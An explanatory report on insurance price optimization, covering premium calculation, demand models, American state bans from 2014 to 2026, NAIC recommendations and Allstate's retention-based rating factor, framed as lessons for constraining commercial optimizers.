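# Bans on Insurance Price Optimization and Their Lessons for Constraining Commercial Optimizers

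## How insurers set prices, and how demand enters the calculation

Price optimization means setting prices with a model of customer demand as well as a model of cost, to maximize a business goal such as profit or retention. Retailers and travel companies had used it for years when American insurers adopted it, according to the *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015) from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American state regulators work together. Two people whom an insurer expects to cost the same can face different premiums under this practice, because one would leave after a price increase and the other would probably stay. Regulators in many American states, Britain and Ireland have restricted it since 2014. The European Union and several American states have also banned pricing by sex, which is a different kind of restriction because sex does help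 predict claims in some kinds of insurance.

An insurer's pricing software is a commercial optimizer, meaning any system, such as software, a pricing team or an AI agent, that searches for the actions that best serve a business goal. The insurance rules restricted these systems but did not change their owners' interest in profit. Anyone who wants to constrain AI systems that sell things faces a similar situation. Judging what the rules achieved requires knowing how insurers set premiums and where demand enters the calculation.

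### From expected claims to a premium

Most sellers know what a product cost them before they sell it. An insurer sells a promise and learns the cost later, so it has to estimate. The actuarial textbook by Werner and Modlin gives the basic formula:

premium = expected claims + cost of handling claims + underwriting expenses + underwriting profit

Underwriting expenses are the costs of finding and serving customers, such as commissions, advertising, offices and taxes. Insurers estimate the cost of claims from how often claims happen and how much they cost on average. In the textbook's example, 2 million insured units (cars, say) produce 100,000 claims, or 5 for every 100 units, and the average claim costs $3,000. Claims therefore cost $150 per unit, so an average premium of $200 leaves $50 for everything else.

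Insurers charge customers different prices because some are riskier to insure than others. The insurer starts with a base rate, the price for a reference customer it has chosen, and multiplies that rate by rating factors, which are numbers attached to characteristics such as age, territory or driving record. Werner and Modlin work through a home insurance renewal with a base rate of 500 dollars. The factors are 1.04 for the amount of cover, 1.10 for the territory, 1.15 for a timber-framed house in an area with middling fire protection, 0.85 for a high deductible (the part of each loss that the customer bears) and 0.70 for a new home with no recent claims. Multiplying the base rate by these factors gives 391 dollars. Extra cover adds 60 dollars and a flat fee adds 50, so the premium is 501 dollars.

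In the United States, an insurer generally has to file these numbers with the state regulator. Some states must approve new rates before the insurer can use them, while others only require a copy. California requires prior approval for private car insurance, according to the NAIC's *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025). Almost every state's law says that rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. "Unfairly discriminatory" here means that price differences do not reflect differences in expected losses and expenses. By this test, it is fair to charge young drivers more if they cost more to insure, but unfair to charge two equally costly drivers different amounts. Britain has relied far more on competition, and Werner and Modlin describe British insurers changing their rates as often as daily.

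### The indicated rate and the selected rate

The cost analysis yields an indicated rate, which is based only on expected claims, expenses and a target profit. The insurer then chooses a selected rate, which has always differed from the indicated rate. *Price Optimization Overview* (Bugbee, Matthews and colleagues, 2014), a paper for the Casualty Actuarial Society, lists the customary reasons. Insurers round factors to convenient values, smooth out odd jumps between neighbouring groups, phase in large changes over several years, and consider rivals' prices and the risk of losing customers.

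Werner and Modlin give the example of an insurer that charges 1,000 dollars on average, although its actuaries calculate that it should charge 1,200. Management might decline the full 20% increase because a rival charges 1,000 and sales are already below target. A higher price earns more from each customer who stays, but fewer stay. Expected profit therefore rises with price up to a point, then falls as lost business outweighs the extra margin.

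For decades managers used their judgment to guess where the peak was, based on the retention ratio (the share of customers who renew) and competitors' prices. Larger datasets later let them estimate it with retention models, which predict how likely a customer is to stay after a given price change. Insurers fit these models to past renewal offers, using each customer's characteristics, the price change and whether the customer renewed. They use the models to estimate price elasticity, or how strongly a customer's chance of buying or renewing falls as the price rises. In Werner and Modlin's sample output, customers who have renewed before are less sensitive to an increase than customers facing their first renewal.

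### The optimizer's problem

With a cost model and a retention model in hand, the problem is short enough to write on one line. For a customer with expected cost c and probability q(p) of renewing at price p, the insurer picks p to maximize

expected profit = (p − c) × q(p)

For example, two customers might each cost an insurer 400 to cover. One shops around and renews at premium p with probability 0.9 − 0.0025(p − 400). The other is loyal and renews with probability 0.9 − 0.001(p − 400). If the premium equals cost, both have a 90% chance of renewing, but each extra 100 lowers the shopper's chance by 25 percentage points and the loyal customer's by only 10.

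If m is the margin, p − 400, expected profit on the shopper is 0.9m − 0.0025m², which peaks at m = 0.9 / (2 × 0.0025) = 180. For the loyal customer, the peak is at m = 0.9 / (2 × 0.001) = 450. The most profitable separate prices are therefore 580 and 850. If the insurer has to charge both customers the same price, total expected profit is 1.8m − 0.0035m², which peaks at a margin of about 257.

| | Separate prices | One price for both |
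|---|---|---|
| Shopper's price | 580 | 657 |
| Shopper's chance of renewing | 45% | 26% |
| Expected profit on the shopper | 81.0 | 66.1 |
| Loyal customer's price | 850 | 657 |
| Loyal customer's chance of renewing | 45% | 64% |
| Expected profit on the loyal customer | 202.5 | 165.3 |
| Total expected profit | 283.5 | 231.4 |

The gap of 270 between the separate prices is unrelated to risk. A ban on separate prices saves the loyal customer about 193, costs the shopper about 77, and reduces the insurer's expected profit by 18%. The insurer could instead charge 850 and give up the shopper's business, but that would bring in only 202.5. The ban therefore moves money from the insurer and the shopper to the loyal customer.

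A ban on price differences also leaves the insurer free to optimize. The single price of 657 is still 257 above cost, and the insurer found that margin by looking at demand. An insurer that just added 5% to cost would charge both customers 420 and expect a profit of 34.6. It is easy to confuse forbidding price differences with forbidding the use of demand, but they are separate restrictions.

The example holds competitors' prices fixed, but a ban that binds every insurer changes those prices too, which shifts both renewal curves. Verschuren (2021), in *Customer Price Sensitivities in Competitive Automobile Insurance Markets*, studied a Dutch car insurance portfolio and found that a policy's price relative to rival offers was crucial to how price-sensitive the customer was. The example therefore shows who gains and who loses at one firm, but not whether the average premium in a market rises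 or falls.

Insurers can set prices for new customers the same way. In *Price Optimisation for New Business*, Tamraz and Yang (2017) replace the probability of renewal with the probability that a customer accepts a first quote, given other insurers' prices.

### How much there is to gain, and what the insurer has to know

Miller and Moulder (2024), in *Optimal Illusion*, ran the calculation on a simulated book of 100,000 renewing customers. They also multiplied the profit if a customer renews by the probability of renewing, but their probability follows an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. They let each price move by at most 20% either way and required the insurer to keep the same volume of risk, measured by expected claims. Optimized prices produced a profit of $14.25 million, 19% more than the $11.96 million from a uniform price change.

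That figure applies only if the insurer knows every customer's elasticity exactly, and no insurer does. When Miller and Moulder added enough noise to the estimates to reduce their correlation with the true values to 0.5, about 60% of the gain disappeared. With worse estimates, the optimizer produced worse results than leaving prices unchanged.

Demand is hard to estimate well because past prices were not random. The standard method, called predict-then-optimize in *Insurance Pricing Optimization via Off-Policy Evaluation* (Günther, Semenovich and Wüthrich, 2026), fits a demand model to historical data and then picks the prices that look best under that model. If the insurer used to raise prices mainly for customers who were likely to stay anyway, price increases will look harmless in the data, and the new prices will reflect that error. Miller and Moulder tested this by training one model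 on prices that an earlier optimizer had set. It underestimated average price sensitivity by more than a third, and the prices it recommended earned no more than a uniform change. A similar model trained on random price variations gained 7%.

Insurers can measure how demand responds to price by experimenting on customers. Miller and Moulder's setup required roughly 5,000 to 10,000 renewals with random price changes of up to 10% to learn even simple differences in elasticity. Günther and colleagues propose randomizing prices for a period, then using the resulting data to evaluate any number of candidate pricing rules without further trials. They tested their method on synthetic travel insurance data. American filing rules hinder such experiments. Bugbee and colleagues point out that an insurer that cannot offer varying prices to individuals cannot measure elasticity directly and has to infer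 it from how customers reacted to past filed rate changes.

An insurer can get some of the benefit of price optimization without measuring elasticity well, by using a plain score for how likely each customer is to stay. In the two-customer example, the best margin is the starting probability of renewal divided by twice the slope. If the shopper's starting probability were 0.6 instead of 0.9, with the slope unchanged, the best margin would drop from 180 to 120. Miller and Moulder derive a similar result for their curved model, where the customer more likely to stay gets the higher price at a given elasticity. A rule that forbids elasticity estimates but permits these retention scores would therefore still allow some price optimization.

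The extra profit from optimized prices also shrank towards zero when Miller and Moulder kept those prices in place over a simplified five-year run. The insurer ended up with customers who were more price-sensitive and more likely to leave than under uniform pricing. An insurer that looks only one year ahead therefore gets part of its extra profit by reducing its number of loyal customers.

### Ratebook, individual and hybrid optimization

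*Price Optimization* (Guven, 2015), a presentation for Towers Watson, a consultancy that sold optimization software, divides the practice into ratebook, individual and hybrid optimization. All three use both cost and demand. The American Academy of Actuaries (2015) explained in an April letter to state regulators that they differ in what the software may change.

Ratebook optimization adjusts the rating factors that an insurer already has, so two customers who match on every rating variable still pay the same. The Casualty Actuarial Society offered this as reassurance, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose the shopper in the example is 30, the loyal customer is 60, and age is already in the rating plan. The software can set the older group's factor at about 1.47 times the younger group's, even though the two groups cost the same to insure, and arrive at 580 and 850 while still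 charging matching customers the same. Age has then become a proxy, a permitted variable that carries information about something the insurer may not use directly. Werner and Modlin list proxies among the ordinary responses to a banned variable, and suggest payment history as a substitute where a state forbids credit scores.

Individual optimization replaces the table of factors with a price computed for each customer from that customer's expected cost and demand. The Academy wrote in 2015 that British drivers with identical risk characteristics could get different premiums on different days, and that it knew of no American state that would allow this in personal insurance. Hybrid optimization keeps the cost-based table and multiplies the result by an additional factor from the demand model. This version is the easiest for a regulator to spot because in the United States, as Guven notes,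 the insurer would have to file the new factor and get it approved.

Any of these can run constrained or unconstrained. A constraint limits the model's output, and the choice of limit matters a lot. Suppose both customers in the example now pay 500 and the insurer caps annual changes at 20%. This year the shopper goes to 580 and the loyal customer to 600. The loyal customer then pays 720 next year and 850 the year after. The cap delays the unconstrained result by two renewals but doesn't change it. Raising a customer's price at successive renewals for reasons other than risk is called price walking, which Britain and Ireland later banned. If each price must instead lie between the current price and an indicated rate of 420, both customers stay at 500, the highest price allowed, because their unconstrained prices are higher. This limit prevents the increases because it is tied to cost.

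An insurer's choice of constraint can matter as much as its choice of goal. When Miller and Moulder set their optimizer to hold the number of customers constant, instead of the volume of risk, it raised prices on large policies and cut them on small ones, because a cheap policy counts as one customer just as an expensive one does. They call this effect perverse.

### What was new

Supporters of price optimization said it only made an old practice more accurate. According to Bugbee and colleagues, insurers used to judge demand subjectively but now quantify it, and they now also calculate how each departure from the cost-based rate affects profit, retention or sales. Guven adds that a formal method removes the bias in human judgment.

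That is true, but the scale also changed. Managers used to apply judgment broadly, for instance to a whole rating territory. An optimizer can try hundreds of thousands of scenarios and move every factor a little. Because the factors multiply, five that each sit 4% above their indications make a premium 22% too high, yet none of them would look odd on its own in a filing. Bugbee and colleagues accept this point and advise actuaries to be ready to explain large numbers of small differences.

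The sharper dispute was over whether regulators had approved rates above the indicated rates as well as below them. Hunter, an actuary and former regulator writing for the Consumer Federation of America, said that in more than 50 years and thousands of rate filings he had never seen a regulator approve a systematic increase above the indicated rates. The departures he had seen were caps on sudden changes or reductions to meet competition. In a second letter, in July, the American Academy of Actuaries (2015) objected that a reduction for one territory may need to be offset, often in the base rate, so that other customers pay more than their indicated rates.

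The Academy is right about the arithmetic, but this doesn't really answer Hunter. An offset in the base rate falls on everyone else alike, whereas an optimizer with a retention model puts the increase on the people who are predicted to stay. That targeting has no clear precedent in the older practice.

The same letter distinguishes modelling demand alone from price optimization, a distinction that anyone drafting a rule needs. An insurer can use a retention model to forecast how many customers it will have next year without using the forecast to set prices.

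By 2013 the practice was common among large American insurers, if a survey by Earnix, another seller of the software, is reliable. According to the NAIC, the survey found that 45% of insurers with more than $1 billion in premiums used some form of optimization. State regulators had received few filings that mentioned it.

### Four kinds of rule

A regulator can intervene in this calculation through rules on its objective, its inputs, the resulting prices or the insurer's process, and the NAIC's paper, which followed a first wave of state bulletins against price optimization, contains options of all four kinds. A rule on the objective limits what the insurer may maximize, for example by forbidding it to set premiums according to how large an increase each customer would tolerate. A rule on inputs excludes certain data, such as a retention score or the customer's sex. A rule on prices restricts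 the result but not the method, for example by requiring equal premiums for customers with the same risk profile. A rule on process requires the insurer to document, test or disclose what it does, for example to explain every selected rate that differs from the indicated one.

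## American state bans on price optimization, 2014 to 2026

According to the NAIC, a 2013 Earnix survey of 73 major insurers found that 55% considered customers' price elasticity and 29% planned to start using price optimization, which 45% of the largest already used. The NAIC suggested that regulators had seen so few filings that mentioned the practice because insurers might not be disclosing it clearly or might be using it outside the rating plans they filed.

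The Consumer Federation of America asked state insurance commissioners in August 2013 to investigate and prohibit price optimization, and reminded them of the request in a November 2014 letter (Consumer Federation of America, 2014). By then one commissioner, Maryland's Therese Goldsmith, had acted. In a bulletin issued on October 31, 2014, she told insurers that price optimization violated existing state law and gave those using it until January 1, 2015, to file a plan to stop. According to Insurance Journal's *Maryland Insurers Using ‘Price Optimization’ Ordered to File Corrective Action Plan* (2014), her agency knew that at least some filings had used it, mainly for car and home insurance, but not how common it was.

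Ohio followed in January 2015, California in February and Florida in May. In March, New York's regulator instead warned insurers that the practice might be illegal and gave them a month to answer questions about it. By October, 12 states and the District of Columbia had issued notices, according to Kaminski Leduc's report to Connecticut's legislature, *The Use of Price Optimization in Insurance Ratemaking* (2015). The total had reached 18 states and the District by May 2016, according to the list in Insurance Journal's *Virginia Reminds Insurers* (2016). It then barely changed for years, and Consumer Reports (2020) still counted about 18 states.

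### The legal argument

These regulators applied the existing test of unfair discrimination instead of asking for new laws. A price difference based on a customer's willingness to pay fails that test because willingness to pay is neither a loss nor an expense. Ohio's insurance department cited a statute under which differences among risks must have "a demonstrable probable effect on losses or expenses", according to PropertyCasualty360's *Ohio Bans Insurer Use of Price Optimization* (2015). In Washington State, Kreidler's *Technical Assistance Advisory 2015-011* (2015) described insurers using statistics, often from outside insurance, to predict who would renew. He argued that a customer's reluctance to shop around doesn't add to the insurer's costs.

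Relying on existing law let regulators issue bans quickly, but it also limited the bans to what that law covered. When the NAIC wrote, Illinois law required fair rates only for workers' compensation and medical liability insurance, so the state's regulator had no such requirement to enforce for car insurance.

A more general limit is that unfair discrimination requires treating customers differently. In the two-customer example from the previous section, an insurer that had to charge a single price used demand to set it at 657, far above the cost of 400. The insurer offers both customers the same price, so it is not discriminating. A regulator would have to find the price excessive instead, which can be hard. Michigan's code, as reproduced in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 1013* (2026), treats a car or home insurance rate as excessive only if it is unreasonably high and the market lacks a reasonable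 degree of competition.

The argument is strongest where an insurer multiplies the premium by a separate demand factor, because the entire factor is unrelated to cost. Ratebook optimization is harder to challenge, because a factor such as age often does predict claims, and a regulator has to show that the factor is larger or smaller than expected claims justify.

### How Ohio, California and Florida defined it

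Because the bulletins interpreted old laws, each regulator had to write its own definition of the banned practice. The three best-known definitions differ more than one would expect given their common purpose.

Ohio's insurance department defined price optimization as varying premiums by factors unrelated to the risk of loss, with the aim of charging each customer "the highest price that the market will bear". This definition covers both the inputs and the objective, but each part leaves a loophole. An insurer that inflates the age factor can say that age is related to risk. The stated aim is also too narrow, because few optimizers charge every customer the most they would pay. For instance, the optimizer in the two-customer example accepted a 55% chance of losing each customer.

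California's insurance department left the insurer's purpose out of its definition. It defined price optimization as "any method of taking into account" the willingness of an individual or class to pay more than others, according to Locke Lord's *California Department Bans Price Optimization* (2015). The word "class" extends the definition to ratebook optimization, in which the insurer never looks at individuals. "Any method" is broad enough to include a manager's hunch that people in one town will tolerate an increase. JD Supra's *California Bans Use of Price Optimization* nevertheless took the main target to be insurers using demand models from vendors such as Earnix. It noted that insurers may still, within limits, adjust cost-based rates to compete in a particular territory. But it is hard to see how an insurer could decide that a territory needs a lower rate without considering what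 customers there will pay.

Florida's insurance commissioner, Kevin McCarty, characterized price optimization mainly by the insurer's objective. In a memorandum quoted in Insurance Journal's *Florida Bans Price Optimization; Insurers Question Definition* (2015), he described it as changing a premium "in order to maximize insurer retention, profitability, written premium, market share" or a combination of these. He added that the practice uses price elasticity.

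Read literally, the three definitions treat some ordinary pricing decisions quite differently:

| Practice | Ohio | California | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surcharging individuals whom a retention model expects to stay | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Raising the factor for a loyal age group above its indicated value | Arguable, since age relates to risk | Covered | Covered |
| Choosing one profit margin for everyone with a demand model | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
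| Phasing in a justified increase so that fewer customers leave | Probably not covered | Arguable | Covered |

Florida's definition is the broadest, and it goes further than the law behind it. McCarty relied on a statute about unfair discrimination, which a uniform margin doesn't violate. Alex Hageli of the Property Casualty Insurers Association of America, a trade group, objected to the last row of the table. Insurers often spread a large increase over several years, sometimes because regulators ask them to, and he feared they would stop. He said the industry shared regulators' concerns about price elasticity but used the term "price optimization" for much more than that.

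Almost every business changes prices to increase profit or keep customers, so a rule against doing so must distinguish the price changes it forbids from ordinary ones. Florida's mention of elasticity helps a little, but it reads more like a description of the practice than a condition for the ban to apply. Britain's regulator later avoided the problem by leaving optimization legal and restricting renewal prices.

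Other states set different limits. Carlton Fields' *Maryland Insurance Administration Prohibits Use of Price Optimization* summarizes Maryland's definition, which specifically mentions a customer's willingness to pay and likelihood of taking actions that lead to leaving. Insurance Journal's *Price Optimization and Insurance* (2026) recounts the bulletin's example of an optimizer that takes into account whether a customer has complained. A complaint suggests that the customer won't accept an increase, so that customer could pay less than an equally risky one who never complained. The Indiana Department of Insurance's *Bulletin 219 Price Optimization* (2015) lists elasticity modelling as a component of price optimization but forbids only using price optimization to set rates, so an insurer could still use an elasticity model for forecasting.

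### What the NAIC recommended

An NAIC task force had been studying price optimization while the states acted, and it approved its white paper in November 2015. It collected definitions of the term from actuaries, vendors, regulators and consumer advocates but declined to recommend one. Companies used the term for retention models, competitor analysis and much else, so the task force advised states to apply the old test of unfair discrimination whatever an insurer called its method. This avoids Hageli's objection and makes it harder for an insurer to escape the rule by renaming a model, but it leaves the insurer to work out what the test forbids.

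The task force did name four things that it considered inconsistent with the law:

- price elasticity of demand
- propensity to shop for insurance
- retention adjustment at an individual level
- a policyholder's propensity to ask questions or file complaints

The list is imprecise because it names price elasticity without distinguishing between estimating it and using it to set prices. The task force's model bulletin for states is clearer, since it forbids adjusting a rate according to an individual policyholder's elasticity. But both texts stress the individual, so whether they cover adjustments for whole groups is open to argument.

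The task force also allowed practices that an insurer can show are cost-based. Retention does affect cost, because an insurer can spread the expense of winning a customer over the years the customer stays. But that reasoning implies that loyal customers should pay less, so an insurer can't use it to defend charging them more based on a retention score.

Before making its recommendations, the task force considered several tighter constraints. A state could require every adjustment to move the current rate towards the indicated rate without passing it. It could exclude any measure of retention from the variables that define a risk class, or forbid optimization of very small classes. It could also require optimized factors to preserve cost-based differences between customers. Only the last constraint would directly prevent the insurer in the two-customer example from using the age factor to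 charge 580 and 850 to customers who cost the same to insure.

### What an optimizer could still do

The final recommendations were looser. They combined a general requirement that rates be cost-based with several permissions that regulators wanted for practical reasons. Each permission leaves insurers some room to choose prices with a demand model.

The task force said that customers with the same risk profile should pay the same premium for the same coverage, but it defined a risk profile as the set of characteristics in the insurer's own rating plan. If the plan includes age, the young shopper and the older loyal customer have different risk profiles, and charging them 580 and 850 satisfies the recommendation even if the difference comes from price optimization. Those prices would still violate the general requirement that rates be cost-based, but a regulator would have to find the violation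 in the size of the age factor.

States were also to allow a selected rate between the current and indicated rates if the insurer's reasons reflected expected losses and expenses. Suppose both customers now pay 700 and the indicated rate is 420. The optimizer can give the shopper the preferred price of 580 and leave the loyal customer at 700, since both prices are within the permitted range. Requiring every rate to move towards the indicated one would change little, because the loyal customer's premium could fall by a single dollar. The condition about losses and expenses rules out setting prices this way, but a regulator can see the selected rate more easily than the reason for it. An insurer could also go outside the range if it disclosed the rate and showed that the rate was consistent with actuarial principles.

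Temporary caps on premium increases also remained lawful when insurers applied them to groups. The caps reasonably protect customers from sudden jumps under a new rating plan, but an insurer can choose which groups to protect. Suppose two groups cost the same to insure, each member pays 500 a year, and the approved premium for both groups rises to 650. If the insurer limits increases to 10% a year for the group that shops around, its members pay 550, then 605, then 650. Members of the loyal group, who have no cap, pay 650 from the start, which is 145 more over the first two years. The difference disappears by the third renewal, as the task force would expect of a temporary cap. The task force advised regulators to examine how long caps last and how they affect other customers, but it did not set a limit.

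Finer rating cells give an insurer more freedom to set prices by demand, because it can defend a wider range of prices as consistent with its cost data. A cell is one combination of rating characteristics, such as drivers of a certain age in a certain territory with a certain kind of car. The task force accepted large numbers of cells as long as they reflected cost and held enough data to be reliable, but cost estimates quickly become less precise as cells shrink. If claims occur independently, the 95% range around an estimated claim frequency is roughly plus or minus 1.96/√n of the estimate, where n is the number of claims. At 5 claims per 100 cars, a cell of 8,000 cars has about 400 claims and a range of 10% either way. A cell of 500 cars has about 25 claims and a range of 39%. Pooling data across cells narrows these ranges, but variation in the size of claims widens them. The task force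 recognized part of this problem when it asked whether the indicated rate should be a single number or any value in a confidence interval, but it left the answer to the states.

An optimizer can also act outside the rating plan. The white paper did not address price optimization in marketing or in deciding whom to insure, and its definition of a rating variable excluded the choice between companies in the same group. A group that owns a cheap insurer and an expensive one could direct loyal customers to the expensive one. In 2026, according to News From The States, Michigan state senator Jeremy Moss said that insurers might also hide discounts and special offers from people they expect to renew.

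### Asking what the model maximizes

To find such practices, the NAIC task force suggested questions that regulators could ask insurers. They included what a model maximizes or minimizes (such as underwriting profit or retention), under which constraints, and whether its inputs relate to losses, expenses or some other aspect of risk. An insurer might also have to disclose its demand models, explain every selected rate that differs from the indicated one, and show how much each existing customer's premium would change. These are rules on process, and the question about maximization is unusual because it directly concerns the model's objective. But the answer has no automatic consequence, and "underwriting profit" would be a true answer for practically every pricing model, including lawful ones.

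Another proposal would test the prices themselves by having an insurer show the distribution of expected loss ratios (expected claims divided by premium) under its current and proposed prices. A wider spread under the proposed prices might mean that some customers were subsidizing others. In the two-customer example, if the cost of 400 is all claims, a single price of 657 gives both customers a loss ratio of 61%, while separate prices give the shopper 69% and the loyal customer 47%. The gap appears whether the insurer set the prices using a retention score, an inflated age factor or a manager's guess.

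This test is probably the most useful idea in the paper, because the regulator doesn't have to decide what counts as price optimization. But it depends on an honest estimate of expected claims, and the task force acknowledged that regulators lacked the data to check most insurers' models and calculations independently. A change in the mix of customers can also widen the distribution. The NAIC made the test and all its other disclosure requirements optional for states.

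### Stability, judgment and who shops around

Insurers' best argument for price optimization was that it could keep premiums stable. When an insurer updates a modern cost model, many small changes can multiply together and move an individual's premium sharply. The Casualty Actuarial Society told the NAIC that optimization could limit this disruption and might lower the long-term cost of providing cover, which would help customers who don't want to shop for insurance every year. Robert Hartwig, president of the industry-funded Insurance Information Institute, said that optimization added precision and let insurers test what-if scenarios without abandoning risk-based pricing.

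The Consumer Federation of America replied that no evidence supported the claims about stability or cost. A cap on annual changes can also limit disruption, without any information about which customers are likely to leave.

 

The two sides also disagreed about who would pay more. Consumer advocates expected it to be low-income and minority customers, who they said had fewer options and shopped less. The surveys in the NAIC paper conflict:

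| Survey | Question | Lower incomes | Higher incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance Information Institute poll | Compared prices at the most recent purchase of car insurance | 68% (under $35,000) | 61% (above $100,000) |
| Insurance Research Council, 2015 | Shopped for car insurance in the past 12 months | 21% (under $20,000) | 26% ($100,000 or more) |

The surveys may conflict because they asked different questions. Someone who compared prices before buying a policy ten years ago, and has renewed it ever since, counts as a shopper in the first survey but not in the second. The second question is more relevant to renewal pricing, and it shows a gap of only 5 percentage points. The Insurance Research Council's figures for race don't fit the advocates' prediction neatly either, because Black respondents were the most likely to have shopped (33%) and Hispanic respondents the least (22%).

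Towers Watson explained that its demand models estimate how likely a customer is to renew or accept a quote, which neither survey measured. How much a customer shops is a different measure, because a person can compare prices every year and still stay, or have no cheaper insurer to switch to. Age may matter more than income. Insurance Journal's *Missouri Joins Other States in Barring Insurers’ Use of Price Optimization* (2016) reports that John Huff, who headed Missouri's insurance department, thought older people were most at risk because they tended to be more loyal. Settling the question would require premiums and expected costs for the same customers, and the surveys had neither.

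### Michigan turns its bulletin into a statute

Michigan's insurance department joined the other states in March 2024 by issuing a bulletin against price optimization (PropertyCasualty360, *Michigan Warns Price Optimization Is Not Permitted*, 2024). In June 2026, Moss introduced a bill to put the ban into law, which was among the broadest attempts so far. The bill treated a car or home insurance rate as unfairly discriminatory if price optimization had affected it, and it defined price optimization to include using "any measure" of a consumer's or group's price elasticity. It also barred insurers from using price optimization to set their underwriting rules, which would have closed part of the gap that the NAIC had left.

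The Insurance Alliance of Michigan, a trade group, supported a ban "in concept" but called the bill unnecessary because existing law already covered the practice. Michigan Public's *Bill to ban basing insurance rates on consumer behavior* (2026) reported that the group also warned the bill might outlaw some discounts below the actuarially justified rate. That concern is reasonable, but insurers also use discounts to optimize prices. Lowering prices only for customers who would otherwise leave creates the same gap as raising them only for customers who will stay.

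MichiganVotes' *2026 Senate Bill 1013 / Public Act 98* (2026) records how legislators tried to change the wording of Michigan's ban. In the Senate, Lana Theis proposed deleting the words "in any way" and limiting the ban to practices "resulting in rates that exceed actuarial justifications", which would have protected discounts. Her amendment failed, and the Senate passed the bill 34 to 3. The House adopted an amendment by Mike Harris that also deleted "in any way" but narrowed the ban differently. It redefined price optimization as charging by a customer's price tolerance in a way that "results in rate or premium adjustments that are not actuarially justified". The House passed the amended bill 97 to 7, the Senate accepted the changes 32 to 2, and Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed it on September 21 as Public Act 98. The act took effect immediately, according to Santiago's *Michigan bans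 price optimization in property and casualty ratemaking* (2026).

Harris's wording differs from Theis's. Hers concerned only rates that were too high, but an adjustment can be "not actuarially justified" whether it raises or lowers a rate, so the final law may still restrict targeted discounts.

The larger change is that an insurer no longer breaks the rule just by using demand to set rates. Suppose an insurer's actuaries can justify any premium from 400 to 440 for two equally costly groups, and the insurer uses a retention model to charge shoppers 400 and loyal customers 440. Under the bill as introduced, both rates would have been unlawful because the insurer used the model. Under the enacted wording, the insurer can argue that both premiums are actuarially justified, so it has made no forbidden adjustment. The law still prohibits a gap like the one between 580 and 850, but it gives insurers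 a reason to defend wide ranges around their indicated rates.

### Texas and West Virginia

Texas acted against price optimization because home insurance had become expensive. The average annual premium rose from less than $2,000 in 2020 to more than $3,500 in 2026, according to Texas Policy Research's *Governor Abbott Directs TDI to Target Texas Home Insurance Costs*. Governor Greg Abbott's measures against the increase included action on price optimization. In September the Texas Department of Insurance told insurers that the practice violated state law for every product it regulates and threatened enforcement, according to WTAW's *Texas Department of Insurance Reminds Insurers That Texas Prohibits Discriminatory Rates*. Abbott said the practice raised costs for loyal customers, but the announcement did not estimate how much of the overall increase it had caused. A ban on price differences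 could leave the average premium unchanged.

The Texas definition mentions both risk and the company's expenses, which is closer to the usual statutory test than Ohio's "risk of loss". It also includes whether a customer is likely to shop around or accept a higher price. Even so, the law firm Foley advised insurers to make sure they could demonstrate "clear risk-correlation for all pricing factors" to protect their models from challenge. That advice shows how easily a ban on price optimization becomes a check on inputs. Age, for example, can correlate with risk even when its pricing factor is much larger than the risk justifies, so an insurer could pass Foley's audit with an optimized ratebook.

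The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Urges States to Follow Texas's Lead and Ban Price Optimization* called the practice a type of surveillance pricing, linking it to the wider dispute over companies using personal data to set prices. West Virginia issued its own bulletin in October. At least 21 states, including Michigan, Texas and West Virginia, and the District of Columbia have now prohibited the practice in some form.

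West Virginia's insurance commissioner, Erin Hunter, wrote that some insurers "may be using" price optimization for personal policies. When Rabb asked what had prompted the warning, Hunter did not explain (*Is Price Optimization Raising its Head Again?*, 2026). The Insurance Information Institute said its researchers knew of no American property and casualty insurer using price optimization, and State Farm denied using it.

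### What is known about compliance

The industry's denial is hard to reconcile with the Earnix survey unless most large users stopped optimizing prices or the industry and Earnix defined the practice differently, both of which are plausible. Earnix, which sold the software, described optimization broadly as a way to fit a rating plan to the competitive environment while meeting actuarial and regulatory standards. The Insurance Information Institute was denying a "discriminatory practice". An insurer that uses a demand model to adjust its ratebook could count as a user in the survey and truthfully say that, by its own definition, it doesn't discriminate.

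Doug Heller of the Consumer Federation of America suspects that insurers have simply changed their vocabulary. He told Michigan Public that they may now call an elasticity model a retention model or a rating tier system, but gave no example. He proposes that executives declare under penalty of perjury that a filing contains no price optimization, under a definition that covers the practice by any name, and that the department train staff to spot suspicious filings. Michigan's department says it already reviews all rate filings for price optimization. But a reviewer looking for a demand factor may not notice that an insurer has moved a cost-based factor by 4%.

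In the early bulletins, Ohio gave insurers until June 30, 2015 to stop optimizing prices and refile their rates, while California and Florida told them to remove the effects of optimization through new filings. No regulator appears to have published how many insurers complied or how much their rates changed. No one seems to have compared loyal customers' premiums before and after a ban with those in states that took no action, though the bans' staggered dates would have made such a study possible. Rabb has requested West Virginia's complaint records, but they may reveal little, since customers who pay more because an insurer expects them not to complain have no easy way of finding out.

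## Allstate's retention model in Maryland and California

Outsiders rarely see how an insurer expects its customers to react to a price increase. The main exception is Allstate, one of the largest car insurers in the United States. It told investors in 2011 that it was using "price optimization", and two years later it asked Maryland's insurance regulator to approve a rating plan that relied on retention models. The regulator kept asking for details until Allstate supplied the current and proposed premiums of 92,792 policyholders. Reporters at The Markup, a nonprofit news organization, later found the filing in a public database.

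### One more factor at the end of the rating plan

When an insurer builds a better model of expected claims, it has to replace its rating plan, and many premiums jump at once. Allstate (2016) told Colorado's regulator that insurers used to replace their plans every 5 to 10 years but might soon do so every 1 to 3. Allstate's new factor, Complementary Group Rating (CGR), let the company keep its old plan and multiply the result by a number chosen separately for almost every customer. With the right numbers, CGR could move premiums partway or exactly to those the new claims model indicated.

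For each Maryland policy, Allstate went through these steps:

1. It took the current premium, which came from the old claims model.
2. It calculated an indicated premium with the new claims model.
3. It estimated how likely the customer was to stay, using one retention model for renewals and another for departures in the middle of a policy.
4. It chose a selected premium, normally between the current and indicated premiums.
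5. It calculated the factor that would turn the old plan's premium into the selected one.

In the last step, Allstate divided the selected premium by the premium under the old plan, after subtracting from both the fixed charges that CGR did not change. For example, if the old premium is 1,000, including 50 in fixed charges, and the selected premium is 1,050, the factor is (1,050 − 50) / (1,000 − 50), or about 1.05. Available factors rose in steps of 0.5%, and Allstate used the closest one to this result that kept the premium between its current and indicated levels. Fewer than 0.3% of the premiums fell outside that range, all by less than half a percent.

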